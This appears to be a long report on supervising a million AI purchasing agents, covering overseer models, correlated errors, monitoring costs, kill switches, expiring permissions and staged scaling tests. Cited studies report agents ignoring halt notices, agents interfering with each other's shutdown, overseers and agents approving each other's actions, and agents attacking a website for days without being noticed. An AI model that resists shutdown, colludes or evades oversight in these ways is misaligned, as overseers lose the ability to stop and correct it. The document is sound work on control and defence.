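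Some decisions don't need a person. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), five models oversaw agents doing back-office work such as refunds. Before each irreversible action, the overseer could let it through or, once per run, replace it with another. The researchers then restored the system to the moment of the replacement and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its own action. On 62 runs that were heading for failure, the replacements raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points. On 25 runs that were going well, each overseer stepped in between one and eight times and did almost no harm.

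A false alarm rate of 4% to 32% is tolerable here because the overseer corrects the agent itself, and a needless correction does little harm. The rate would be unworkable if every alarm went to a person. The company can therefore let overseers take quick, harmless steps on their own, such as making an agent look up a price again, and involve the supervisor only when a wrong response would do serious harm. It should choose its overseers by testing them live. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards, with a gain of 45 points, but the weakest at preventing them, with a gain of 31.

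Several weak overseers can also work together. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have each one score a proposed action and a safe alternative, such as doing nothing. The sum of the differences is a measure of concern, and the system chooses the action with the highest

value to the agent − λ × concern

If a purchase is worth 5 and the concern is 3, the agent buys when λ is 1 and does nothing when λ is 2. The system adjusts λ after every action. With a target of one violation in 100 actions, λ rises by 0.99 of a step after a violation and falls by 0.01 of a step after a clean action, so it holds steady only when violations occur at the target rate. In tests, weaker overseers kept the violations of a stronger, deliberately misaligned programming agent close to the chosen rate. The method depends on learning soon whether each action was a violation.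 The company soon finds out about late deliveries, but seldom about slightly inflated prices.

### Overseers that share the agents' faults

An overseer built on a language model may make the same mistakes as the agents it watches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to give the same wrong answers, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or a basic design. Buying the overseer from another company gives only limited protection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

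If an agent and its overseer each got 1% of deals wrong and their errors were independent, the overseer would miss one in 100 of the agent's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.60, which Shi and colleagues measured between two companies' models, it would miss 60 in 100. They measured 0.41 between people and models, at which a person would miss 42 in 100. They used hard questions that people and models got wrong about a third of the time, so applying these correlations to rare errors is a guess. Still, it suggests that a second model is worth having, and that multiplying the error rates as if they were independent would greatly underestimate how many mistakes get through.

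The objection is therefore a reason to use different kinds of overseer. Code that compares a price with last week's isn't vulnerable to persuasive messages, as a language model is. People share fewer errors with a model than another model does, which is the best argument for keeping the supervisor's audits. This advantage shrinks when the person sees the model's work first. On questions the model had got wrong, Shi and colleagues' raters answered correctly 36.7% of the time on their own and 20.6% of the time when shown a list of the model's suggested answers, though the researchers didn't assign people to the two conditions at random. Overseers should also have no dealings with the agents they watch, given the reciprocal approvals in the PyBot experiment.

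### Summaries of summaries

A supervisor who wants to know why a total changed needs an account of what the agents did. The usual method is to summarise in layers. *HERCULES*, a program published in 2025, sorts texts into groups, then sorts those groups into larger ones, and so on. For each group, it gives a model a sample of the original texts, and for the larger groups it can add shortened summaries of some of the groups inside them. The model then writes a short title and a sentence or two of summary.

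Each layer of summaries leaves out whatever its writer didn't see. Suppose each first-layer summary covers 1,000 deals, each second-layer summary covers 1,000 first-layer summaries, and the supervisor's page consists of 20 second-layer summaries. If each writer reads a sample of ten, the first-layer writer has a 1% chance of reading a given deal, and the second-layer writer has a 1% chance of reading the summary that covers it. Of the 20 bad deals a day, one would reach the page about every 500 days, even if every writer who saw one mentioned it.

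Some facts can pass through any number of layers without losing accuracy. Sums and counts add up exactly, and averages stay exact only if each layer passes on the sum and the count. If every layer passes on its ten largest deals unchanged, the supervisor's page will contain the ten largest in the whole company. So ordinary code should pass the numbers and the extreme cases upward, and models should write only the explanations.

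The company also has to keep the original records. Jarmak warns against letting a model repeatedly rewrite its own summaries, because each version can only draw on what the previous one kept. For example, a rewrite of a service's profile may keep the current owner's name but remove that of the previous owner, who approved the decision now in question. Software can rebuild the summary from the original records.

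To test a summary for invented claims, the supervisor picks a sentence, such as "no packaging supplier raised its prices this week", and checks it against the records it cites. To find omissions, the supervisor picks a few records at random and checks whether the summary accounts for them. Twenty such checks a day will probably miss a rare omission, but they will soon reveal whether the summaries are often wrong.

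Links to the records also help models that oversee agents. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that cuts an agent's history into numbered pieces, groups them into requests, actions and responses, and passes them to a model that looks for decisions a user should verify. In most comparisons across eight models, this improved both the choice of decisions and the evidence the models cited. In real programming sessions where the user later objected to a decision, Claude Sonnet 5's score for finding it rose from 0.38 to 0.48 out of 1. No model scored above 0.61 on any measure in those sessions, so a list of "decisions to check" will miss many.

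*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) shows what the supervisor's screen might look like. In its example, a user asks agents to plan a trip to San Francisco. The screen shows only the main goals, such as flight, hotel and itinerary, and the user can open each to see its steps. The system turns each goal into conditions that software can check. When the flight clashes with an evening show, the system marks both, proposes repairs with their likely cost and risk, and pauses only the affected parts of the plan.

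Pausing only the affected parts matters more as the population grows, because one dispute over a pallet shouldn't stop a million agents. But the example has a handful of goals, and Zhou has not yet tested the design on users. If one in 10,000 of the company's deals clashed with another, the screen would mark 2,000 clashes a day, so agents or overseers would have to settle most of them. OrchVis also hides the steps once a goal is met, which saves attention but would have hidden what the Pilates agent did. The supervisor's random audits should therefore include goals that the screen shows as achieved.

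### What watching costs

Short records are cheap to store. If the record of a deal, including all its messages, takes ten kilobytes, a day's records take 200 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them for a year costs $48. Having a model read them means processing about 50 billion tokens, which costs $50,000 at a dollar per million tokens, or a twentieth of the day's purchasing budget.

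Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, consider full logging impractical for a business such as a bank, because it would mean recording every step of every agent's reasoning and because different firms hold parts of the data. They recommend matching the detail of the logs to the risk, and point to network engineers who record one data packet in 1,000. Sampling like this suits common problems, but a log of one deal in 1,000 would contain one of the company's 20 daily bad deals only about every 50 days. The company does better to keep a short record of every deal and the agents' full reasoning only for large or unusual ones.

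The overseers can cost more than the records. Those that Canale and Soulis tested wrote between about 1,000 and 8,700 tokens per check. At a dollar per million tokens, checking every deal once would cost the company $20,000 to $173,000 a day, and the two best overseers wrote the most. The usual way to save money is to run a cheap check on everything and an expensive one on whatever it flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to cut the extra computing for one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%. If cheap rules passed 1% of the company's deals to the most expensive overseer, the daily bill would fall from $173,000 to about $1,700. But the expensive overseer checks only the deals that the rules flag. If the rules miss half of the bad deals, the company will learn of those only from its totals, its random audits or a supplier's complaint.

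## Changing course and stopping the system

When the supervisor learns from a total, an audit or a complaint that something is wrong, the purchasing company's agents are still closing 231 deals a second. If a correction takes ten minutes to take effect, about 139,000 more deals go through, worth roughly $6,900 at five cents each.

### What a delay can cost

The delay runs from the moment the fault begins until the last agent stops, so it includes the time the supervisor takes to notice and decide. Spending during that time has a ceiling:

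loss ≤ deals per second × most money per deal × delay in seconds

The loss also can't exceed what the agents could still spend, which is their unspent shares plus what remains in the pool. At noon on an ordinary day that is $500,000, so the formula gives the lower limit. At five minutes to midnight only about $3,500 remains, so a ten-minute delay can't cost the $6,900 that the formula gives.

The formula should use the highest rate the system allows, because a fault may speed the agents up. The company's ledger handles 1,125 updates a second and each deal takes two, so the system can complete at most about 560 deals a second. With a ceiling of ten cents per deal, the company could lose up to $33,750 in ten minutes. Without that ceiling, only the unspent money would limit the loss. Neither limit covers harm that costs the company no money.

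Noticing a fault is usually the slowest step in stopping it. A supervisor who checks the totals every hour may let a fault run through 833,000 deals, worth $41,667. The agents work overnight, so a fault that begins at the end of the working day could use up two thirds of a daily budget before the supervisor returns in the morning.

The 2012 failure at the American broker Knight Capital showed that watching a fault helps little without an automatic stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers that sent out share orders. Old code on that server no longer tracked which orders it had already filled, so it made four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

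Knight's senior staff saw a huge position building in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alarms. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

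The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above pre-set capital limits. Knight was the first company the SEC pursued under the rule, and it agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013). In its order against Knight, the SEC also faulted the company for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a failing system.

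The purchasing company can copy both requirements. Its gate could stop all buying when spending in any ten minutes passes $14,000, twice the average, and a written rule could let whoever is on duty stop the agents without asking first. Lack of authority to stop a system seems to be a common problem. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes Oren Perez's analysis of 1,213 AI incidents, about 80% of which had no usable stop. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical.

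### From a new goal to a full stop

The supervisor can intervene in several ways, listed here from mildest to strongest. The times are rough estimates for a company whose deals all pass through one gate.

| Intervention | When it takes effect | What it disrupts | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a goal | At each agent's next deal, often an hour away | Little at once, though agents may interpret the goal differently | Compare the next few hours' deals with earlier ones |
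| Change a price | Within minutes | Plans based on the old price | Check that demand moves the right way |
| Cut every agent's share | After about 25 minutes | Negotiations that agents can no longer pay for | Add up the shares in the ledger |
| Change a rule at the gate | Within seconds | Agreements that satisfied the old rule | Send a test deal to every copy of the gate |
| Pause one kind of action | Within seconds | Purchases that depend on it | Look for later orders of that kind in suppliers' records |
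| Withdraw a group's authority | When the gate next updates its list | The group's open agreements and its sub-agents' work | Try a deal in the group's name |
| Stop everything | Within seconds | All supplies, including urgent ones | Compare the log with suppliers' and bank records |

Cutting shares takes about 25 minutes because the ledger has to change a million entries and its normal work leaves room for only about 660 extra updates a second. Lowering the cap on total spending changes one entry and takes effect immediately, so a supervisor in a hurry should change a number that a single component holds.

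Knight's missed server shows why every copy of the gate should be tested. If the company ran ten copies and one kept the old rule, about 13,900 deals would bypass the new rule in ten minutes.

Slowing the agents down is a milder measure than pausing them. In Besanson's purchasing simulation, automatic throttling cut overspending within a time window by 89.5% compared with a system that only checked coded rules before each action.

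Withdrawing authority from a group works best if the company has divided its agents beforehand. One of its 240 groups closes about one deal a second, so ten more minutes of that group's buying would cost about $29. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each workload a separate identity so that staff can revoke its access alone. The supervisor still has to know which group to stop, an objection that Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raises in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, an article about a commercial kill switch. If the supervisor can't tell in time, it is usually cheaper to stop a larger group that certainly contains the faulty agents than to keep looking.

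### Asking agents to stop

A stop should not depend on the agents' cooperation. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a notice to halt partway through a routine server check. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in their command output. When it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. In a further test with six models, requests alone stopped 23% of the agents, while software that ended the run when the notice appeared stopped all 120.

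These models are old, and current ones may well obey more often. But if only 1% of a million agents ignored a request to stop, 10,000 would still be buying. Agents may also interfere with each other's shutdown. Financial Express reports on laboratory experiments with 17 models in which agents did this in 38.3% of runs, against 8.4% in control runs. Nobody has shown that deployed agents do the same.

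Even the stop functions that come with agent software can fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. An action could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. In five of the six, when an agent started several actions together and one was paused for human approval, another could still go ahead. With live models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. A gate outside the frameworks blocked every such failure and could admit about 12,000 actions a second, some 50 times the company's average load. The gate works only if every action has to pass through it.

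Stopping an agent also does not recall what it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that another system has received and will still carry out. It also cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to cut network access and the agents' connection to the computers running their models. For the company, stopping the system completely therefore means closing the gate, cutting network access and then asking the bank which payments are still pending.

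### Permissions that expire

A stop order fails if it doesn't reach an agent. The company can avoid this by giving agents permissions that expire after a few minutes and renewing them for as long as all is well, so that an agent stops when no renewal arrives.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes such a design for agents that run jobs on supercomputers. Each machine regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, that reports whether its security hardware has detected tampering. In return, a group of coordinating computers grants it a *lease*, a permission that expires. A small program around each process pauses it when the lease runs out and resumes it when a new one arrives. The group grants at most one lease per heartbeat, so an intruder gains nothing by replaying an old heartbeat. If fewer than two coordinating computers remain, the group can't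 renew leases and all work halts. Metere's company makes the software. Leases limit which agents may act, but an agent with a valid lease can still do the wrong thing.

Suppose the purchasing company's permissions last five minutes and the system renews them every minute. If the supervisor stops the renewals, all the agents stop within five minutes. At the usual pace, they would make at most 69,400 more deals, worth about $3,500 in total. A failure of the renewal system that lasts less than four minutes does no harm, but a ten-minute failure halts buying for five or six minutes. Shorter permissions would stop the agents sooner but cause more accidental halts. Renewing a million permissions one by one would take 16,667 messages a second, while renewing them for 240 groups takes four.

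The same method works overnight. Before going home, the supervisor can sign a permission that lasts until nine the next morning and has its own small budget. If the supervisor falls ill and nobody signs the next one, the agents stop buying everything except essentials, such as medicines, that the company has exempted in advance.

### Half-finished agreements

A full stop interrupts about 27,800 negotiations, worth some $1,390. The supervisor can drop these, since neither side has committed itself. Orders that suppliers have accepted are a bigger problem. If delivery takes two days, 40 million orders worth $2 million are on their way at any moment, and most of them have nothing to do with the fault. The company needs a rule for each stage:

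- If the agents are still negotiating, cancel, and tell the other side.
- If the supplier has accepted but still allows cancellation, cancel only the orders that the fault affected.
- If cancellation is no longer possible, honour the order, then return or resell goods nobody needs.
- If the order is part of a larger bargain, work out whether finishing the rest costs less than undoing what the agents have done.

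The air filters from the earlier example show why the last rule matters. Two agents had bought 5,000 filters for $210, and a third was to arrange delivery for $60. If the system halts between the purchase and the delivery, the company has paid $210 for filters it can't use, while letting the third agent finish costs $60. If a halt ends a bargain after the supplier or the company has spent money on it, the other may have to *compensate* the one that spent the money.

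A staged halt often does less harm than a sudden one, which can leave bargains half completed. The gate first refuses new negotiations, then gives open ones two minutes to finish, and after that allows only purchases that complete an earlier bargain. At the usual rate, agents can make at most another 27,800 deals in those two minutes. When every further action does damage, as when agents are attacking a website, the supervisor should stop everything at once and accept the broken bargains.

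Paused agents should also tell their partners that they are waiting. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. An agent that simply waits for its user can wreck a joint plan, because the others are waiting for the agent. The researchers therefore let agents postpone the shared deadline, which inconvenienced everyone somewhat but gave the user more time to answer.

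After a ten-minute stop, the agents have about 139,000 deals to catch up on. The ledger can handle about 330 deals a second beyond the normal load, so the backlog takes seven minutes to clear, or longer if a million agents keep retrying at once. The company should therefore let the groups back in one at a time.

### What a five-second pause did

The best-known halt in electronic trading came during the crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, traces the crash to a program that set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the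 selling program sell faster.

Software at CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to CME Group (2010). The purchasing company could likewise pause its orders while leaving its agents free to withdraw offers.

The pause covered only the futures. CME Group testified that futures prices stopped falling while the linked share market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but pausing only one of two connected markets is a real risk. If the company's gate blocks purchases of one part, agents may rush to buy its substitute, so the pause should cover both.

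Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 share trades whose prices were at least 60% away from those just before the crash. They chose that threshold only after the crash, so nobody trading during it could know which trades would stand. A company can spare its suppliers this uncertainty by telling them its cancellation rules in advance.

The comparison with trading has limits:

- An exchange can halt everyone who trades on it. The company can halt only its own agents, and in open environments, as Reid and colleagues note, no central authority governs the whole.
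- A trader can usually undo a purchase by selling the same shares, at a loss if necessary. Nobody else wants labels with the company's name on them.
- A crash shows in public prices within seconds, while an overcharge of a cent per deal may take days to find.
- A trading program whose orders the exchange rejects normally has no other way to trade. An agent may look for one.

The evidence from trading therefore supports automatic limits more strongly than short pauses. The five-second trading pause gave other buyers time to come in, but negotiating agents that resume with the same instructions and suppliers may carry on as before.

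### Correcting too hard

A supervisor who reacts late and too strongly can make spending swing, much as delay did to the price of computing capacity. Suppose a surge puts spending 20% above plan, and each hourly report shows the figure from an hour earlier. The supervisor then tightens or loosens the limits by some fraction of the gap in the report. Spending compared with plan develops like this:

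| Correction each hour | Hour 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap | +20% | +20% | +10% | 0 | −5% | −5% | −2.5% |
| The whole gap | +20% | +20% | 0 | −20% | −20% | 0 | +20% |
| One and a half times the gap | +20% | +20% | −10% | −40% | −25% | +35% | +72.5% |

A supervisor who corrects the whole gap brings spending back to plan at hour 2. But the next report still shows the old overspending, so the supervisor corrects it again, and spending swings forever between 20% too much and 20% too little. In this model, the swings die out if each correction is smaller than the gap, and spending never falls below plan if each correction is a quarter of the gap or less. Making one full correction and then waiting until a report reflects it also works.

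While the orders were pouring out, Knight's staff made a worse mistake. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old code then began to run on those too. If they had disconnected the servers first, they could have looked for the cause without losing $10 million a minute.

### Trials with large groups

The largest planned trial of stopping a group of AI agents appears to be Metere's, which paused 16 agents for 10.2 seconds. Larger groups have stopped only after incidents. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face for several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Zee News' *AI goes rogue?* reports that the developers noticed only after several days. Separately, OpenAI agents left some 18,000 posts on an old German wiki. Their activity collapsed a day after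 staff found out. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by outside researchers, concludes that this was probably because the company intervened. At the purchasing company's pace, agents would make 20 million deals during a one-day delay.

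## Testing the system as the number of agents grows

The purchasing company could test everything described so far, from the limits to the emergency stop, on ten agents. A successful trial would confirm that the parts work together, but it would reveal little about a million agents, because many of the problems that can arise at that size cannot happen among ten.

### What ten agents can't show

Ten agents spend $10 of a $1 million budget and use 6 of the 600,000 units of computing capacity, so they never come near either limit. The company can lower these limits for a trial, but it can't reduce the capacity of its suppliers, ledger or supervisor to match. If suppliers trade for only eight hours a day, the ledger's 1,125 updates a second are enough for 810,000 agents, so even a trial with 500,000 would not reach the ledger's limit.

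Small tests also miss rare problems. The supervisor can answer about 96 urgent questions a day in time, which for a million agents is one for every 208,000 deals. Ten agents close 200 deals a day, so at that rate they would raise one question about every three years. By the rule of thumb for clean samples, the company would have to watch them for 8.6 years without a question before it could be 95% confident that a million agents wouldn't overload the supervisor.

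Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion. Good behaviour in pairs also may not carry over to groups. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested models by having copies of each one play games together without communicating. Pairs mostly did better than the Nash equilibrium, the outcome at which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But most models did worse than the equilibrium when they played in teams and each player had three possible actions.

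Agents built on the same model also make the same mistakes at the same time. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. It converts *n* agents into the number of independent agents that would provide as much information:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The correlation between agents, ρ, is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always agree. If ρ stays the same as the group grows, the effective number of independent agents can never exceed 1/ρ. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 agents that read one another's answers were equivalent to about 1.2 independent agents.

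Even a small correlation between agents' errors matters in a large population. Suppose each of the company's agents typically spends 50 cents more or less than planned. If the agents err independently, the total for a million of them typically misses the plan by $500. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.01, it typically misses by $50,000. Among ten agents, the same correlation raises the typical miss only from $1.58 to $1.65, a difference that would be hard to notice.

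Small trials can still help if there are enough of them. Bertalanič and Fortuna used teams of up to five to predict the results for teams of 30, with an average error of at most 12%. They tested small open models on hundreds of questions. The company could likewise run the same ten-agent trial hundreds of times, estimate ρ and calculate the effect on a million agents. This would apply the formula to far more agents than anyone has tested it on, and it would leave out shortages. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, only mixing models of different designs raised the ceiling on the effective number, which is a reason to run the company's agents on more than one model.

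### How groups change as they grow

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) varied the size of a group while controlling what each agent knew. They picked one of 28 flags and showed each agent only a small piece of it. In the main experiment, agents running on GPT-4o met in random pairs, and one told the other which country it suspected and why. The researchers tested groups of 4 to 128 agents, with 40 trials for each size. The average share of agents with the right answer rose as groups grew to 16 agents, then fell in larger groups.

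The groups also failed in different ways. The table gives the share of trials that ended in each outcome. Each share is a range because it depends on how strictly one defines agreement. In the remaining trials, the answers were scattered among many countries.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
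| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Pavlova and Tanaka attribute the change to the evidence a group is likely to have. Suppose one agent in five sees a piece that settles the question, and one in fifty sees a piece that looks like another country's flag. Among 4 agents, there is a 41% chance that nobody has the decisive piece, and the group may settle on a wrong answer by accident. Among 16, at least one agent almost certainly has it, and there is a 72% chance that nobody has the misleading one. Among 128, there is a 92% chance that at least one agent has the misleading piece. That agent won't give way, because what it sees supports its view, and it keeps persuading agents that are unsure, which accounts for the splits. In the researchers' model, the peak in accuracy appeared only when they also included how misleading the evidence was in each trial.

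Corrections also worked less well in larger groups. When the researchers gave an unmistakable piece of the flag to one agent in eight, accuracy improved by 40% in groups of 8 but only about 17% in groups of 128. A company that tests corrections on a small group will probably overestimate how well they work in a large one. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying the results directly to working systems, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the problem with relying on small tests doesn't depend on the model. If a supplier sends a misleading offer to one agent in 10,000, a ten-agent trial will almost certainly miss it, and about 100 agents in the full population will receive it.

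Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* describes a test in which Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs put 50 agents running on a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, into Minecraft for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in 90 seconds. Of the 49 other agents, 46 sent their first message to Ada, whose name was at the top of the directory. Ada received 616 direct messages, about one every 18 seconds, and became the leader without an election. If the company's agents treated their directory the same way, about 940,000 of them would send their first message to whichever agent was listed first.

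In a Minecraft test, monsters killed 22 characters in the first 20 minutes, and the group became cautious. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* describes how Ada later suspended distant exploration and kept agents in lit shelters, after which food ran short. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* recounts how four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal. After one agent ate a chicken that Ada had thrown to another, messages about throwing rose from 7 to 125, and 85 of those were warnings. This was a single run with one model, so it can't show how often such things happen. None of these events broke a rule, so a company that checked only whether agents stayed within its limits would have approved the colony.

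Output can also grow while efficiency falls. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models finished more tasks when the group doubled from 10 to 20 agents, but efficiency scores fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, trace diminishing returns among identical agents mainly to coordination overhead. When agents share a fixed number of steps, performance can peak with very few agents. In *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, performance generally rose and then fell as the group grew from one agent to five.

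### Tasks that favour large numbers

These results seem to conflict with the Navier–Stokes run, in which about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem. The difference lies in the task. If each of many independent attempts has a chance *p* of success and one success is enough, the chance that *n* attempts succeed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt at a proof succeeds with probability *p* = 1/10,000, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% with ten attempts and 63% with 10,000. Failed attempts use up only computing time, because a proof checker can pick out the right answer. In purchasing, the same arithmetic works against the company, because even rare failures are bound to happen among 20 million deals a day, and the good deals don't cancel them.

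Large numbers also help when a job splits into largely independent parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, compared single agents with four kinds of team under equal computing budgets, across 260 combinations of model, team design and task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent. On a planning test based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. One agent could look up a recipe, place the stone and craft a wall in three moves, while a team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and used up its budget on messages.

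Adding agents also tended to hurt when one agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that threshold still holds, fewer tasks will gain from a team as models improve. However, the study compared team designs more than team sizes. Its formula explained only 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the cases held back for testing.

Software development can suit large groups of agents because programmers can divide the software into parts and test each one. Simon Willison describes on his weblog how Cursor used thousands of parallel agents to build a web browser from scratch. In an October 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that more agents finish independent jobs faster but argues that their gains on harder problems flatten quickly. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as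 the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows as the tenth root.

Most of the company's 20 million deals are independent of one another, so the work can be divided among a million agents. The danger is in what the agents share, such as the budget, the suppliers and the supervisor's time, so the company should focus most of its testing there.

### Enlarging the population in steps

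The company can approach a million agents in four stages:

1. *Simulation.* The agents buy from software that plays the suppliers. If language models negotiated both sides at 1.2 cents a deal, a simulated day would cost $240,000. With models for 1% of the deals and simple programs for the rest, it costs about $2,400. The simple programs need some mistakes in common, such as misreading the same price format, or the simulation will leave out the correlated errors.
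2. *Shadow running.* The agents receive copies of real offers and send their agreements to the gate, which records its verdicts but orders nothing. The old purchasing system goes on buying, and the company compares the two. This tests the agents' judgement but not the suppliers' response, since an order that nobody places doesn't use up stock or raise a price.
3. *A small release.* A thousand agents buy with real money under limits a thousand times smaller, such as $1,000 a day in total and $250 with any one supplier, so that they actually reach them.
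4. *Enlargement.* The company goes to 10,000 agents, then 100,000, and after that at most doubles the number each time. A tenfold increase multiplies the possible pairs by 100, while doubling multiplies them by four.

For each size, the table shows how many urgent questions a day the company can accept if a million agents are to send the supervisor no more than 96 a day. The last column shows how long the agents would have to go without sending any urgent questions to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is low enough.

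| Agents | Deals a day | Urgent questions allowed a day | Time without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 31 days |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 10 | 7.5 hours |
| 1 million | 20 million | 96 | 45 minutes |

A thousand agents that together raise one question a day may look well behaved, but a million like them would raise a thousand questions a day. This calculation assumes that questions are independent, but they often come in bursts, so the company should stay at each size for at least a few weeks.

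Before each enlargement, the system has to meet five conditions. The company would set its own numbers, but these fit the example:

| Measure | Condition for going on |
|---|---|
| Hard limits broken | None, even during planted faults |
| Urgent questions | At most one per 208,000 deals |
| Recovery from a planted fault | Within an hour, and in less than twice the time it took at the previous size |
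| Confirmed stop | No new orders in suppliers' records five minutes after the stop |
| Planted faults | The supervisor finds all 29 |

A single broken hard limit is enough to halt the enlargement, because it means there is a way around the gate. The recovery condition covers the trend in recovery time as well as the time itself. A system that recovers in 30 seconds with 1,000 agents, 5 minutes with 10,000 and 50 minutes with 100,000 stays within an hour each time, but at that rate it would take more than eight hours with a million. A supervisor who normally finds 90% of planted faults would find all 29 less than 5% of the time.

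Planted faults are necessary because a low number of questions can mean either that little is going wrong or that the overseers are missing problems. Somebody other than the supervisor should plant the faults at times the supervisor can't predict, using purchases that the company can cancel. They can, for example, instruct a few agents to misbehave. They should also plant some faults among the coordinating agents. *What is Project Sid?*, an account of 2024 experiments with up to 1,000 agents in Minecraft, describes how one agent's failure to communicate could lead a whole group further and further from its goal.

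Tests should keep the number of faulty agents the same as the population grows. An agent that can get around the gate is as dangerous among a million agents as among a thousand, but it is a thousand times harder to find.

If the system fails a condition, the company goes back to the last size that passed. It should also go back several steps when it changes the agents' model or instructions. In one version of the Flag Game, changing only the instructions on how much weight agents should give one another's reports raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. A change in wording might just as easily lower accuracy, and a million agents would all get the new wording at once.

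### DARPA's targets

The most explicit published targets for growth come from DICE, DARPA's programme for self-organising collectives. The call for proposals from the Information Processing Techniques Office divides it into three phases, with the first planned to begin in February 2027:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
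| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Growth in messages needed to recover | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n* |
| Steps an agent must keep to its role | Several, without attacks | 1,000, under attack | 10,000, under attack |

DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE) Questions and Answers (Q&As)* confirms that the agency's evaluations will use these numbers of agents, and explains that the second-to-last row concerns the messages a collective needs to recover from a disruption, such as the loss of an agent. Total traffic stays at ten messages per agent in every phase. The Phase 1 recovery target is loose, since 500² is 250,000, or 50 times the messages in the whole mission. By Phase 3 the target is 100,000 messages, a tenth of the mission's total. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they limit how fast the traffic may grow but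 not its exact amount.

DICE first compares its collectives with a centrally organised system and later has teams compete against one another. The first phase concentrates on harmless failures and the second on deliberate sabotage. Evaluators will instruct some agents to act as if they had failed or gone rogue. If each deal takes 12 messages, even the million messages of the last phase equal only about six minutes of the purchasing company's traffic.

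DARPA wants the collective to act "while remaining under our control". In practice a person assigns the mission and the agents carry it out without continuous intervention. The programme measures control by whether agents keep to their roles and the mission. One suggested measure divides an agent's error into a systematic part and a random part:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

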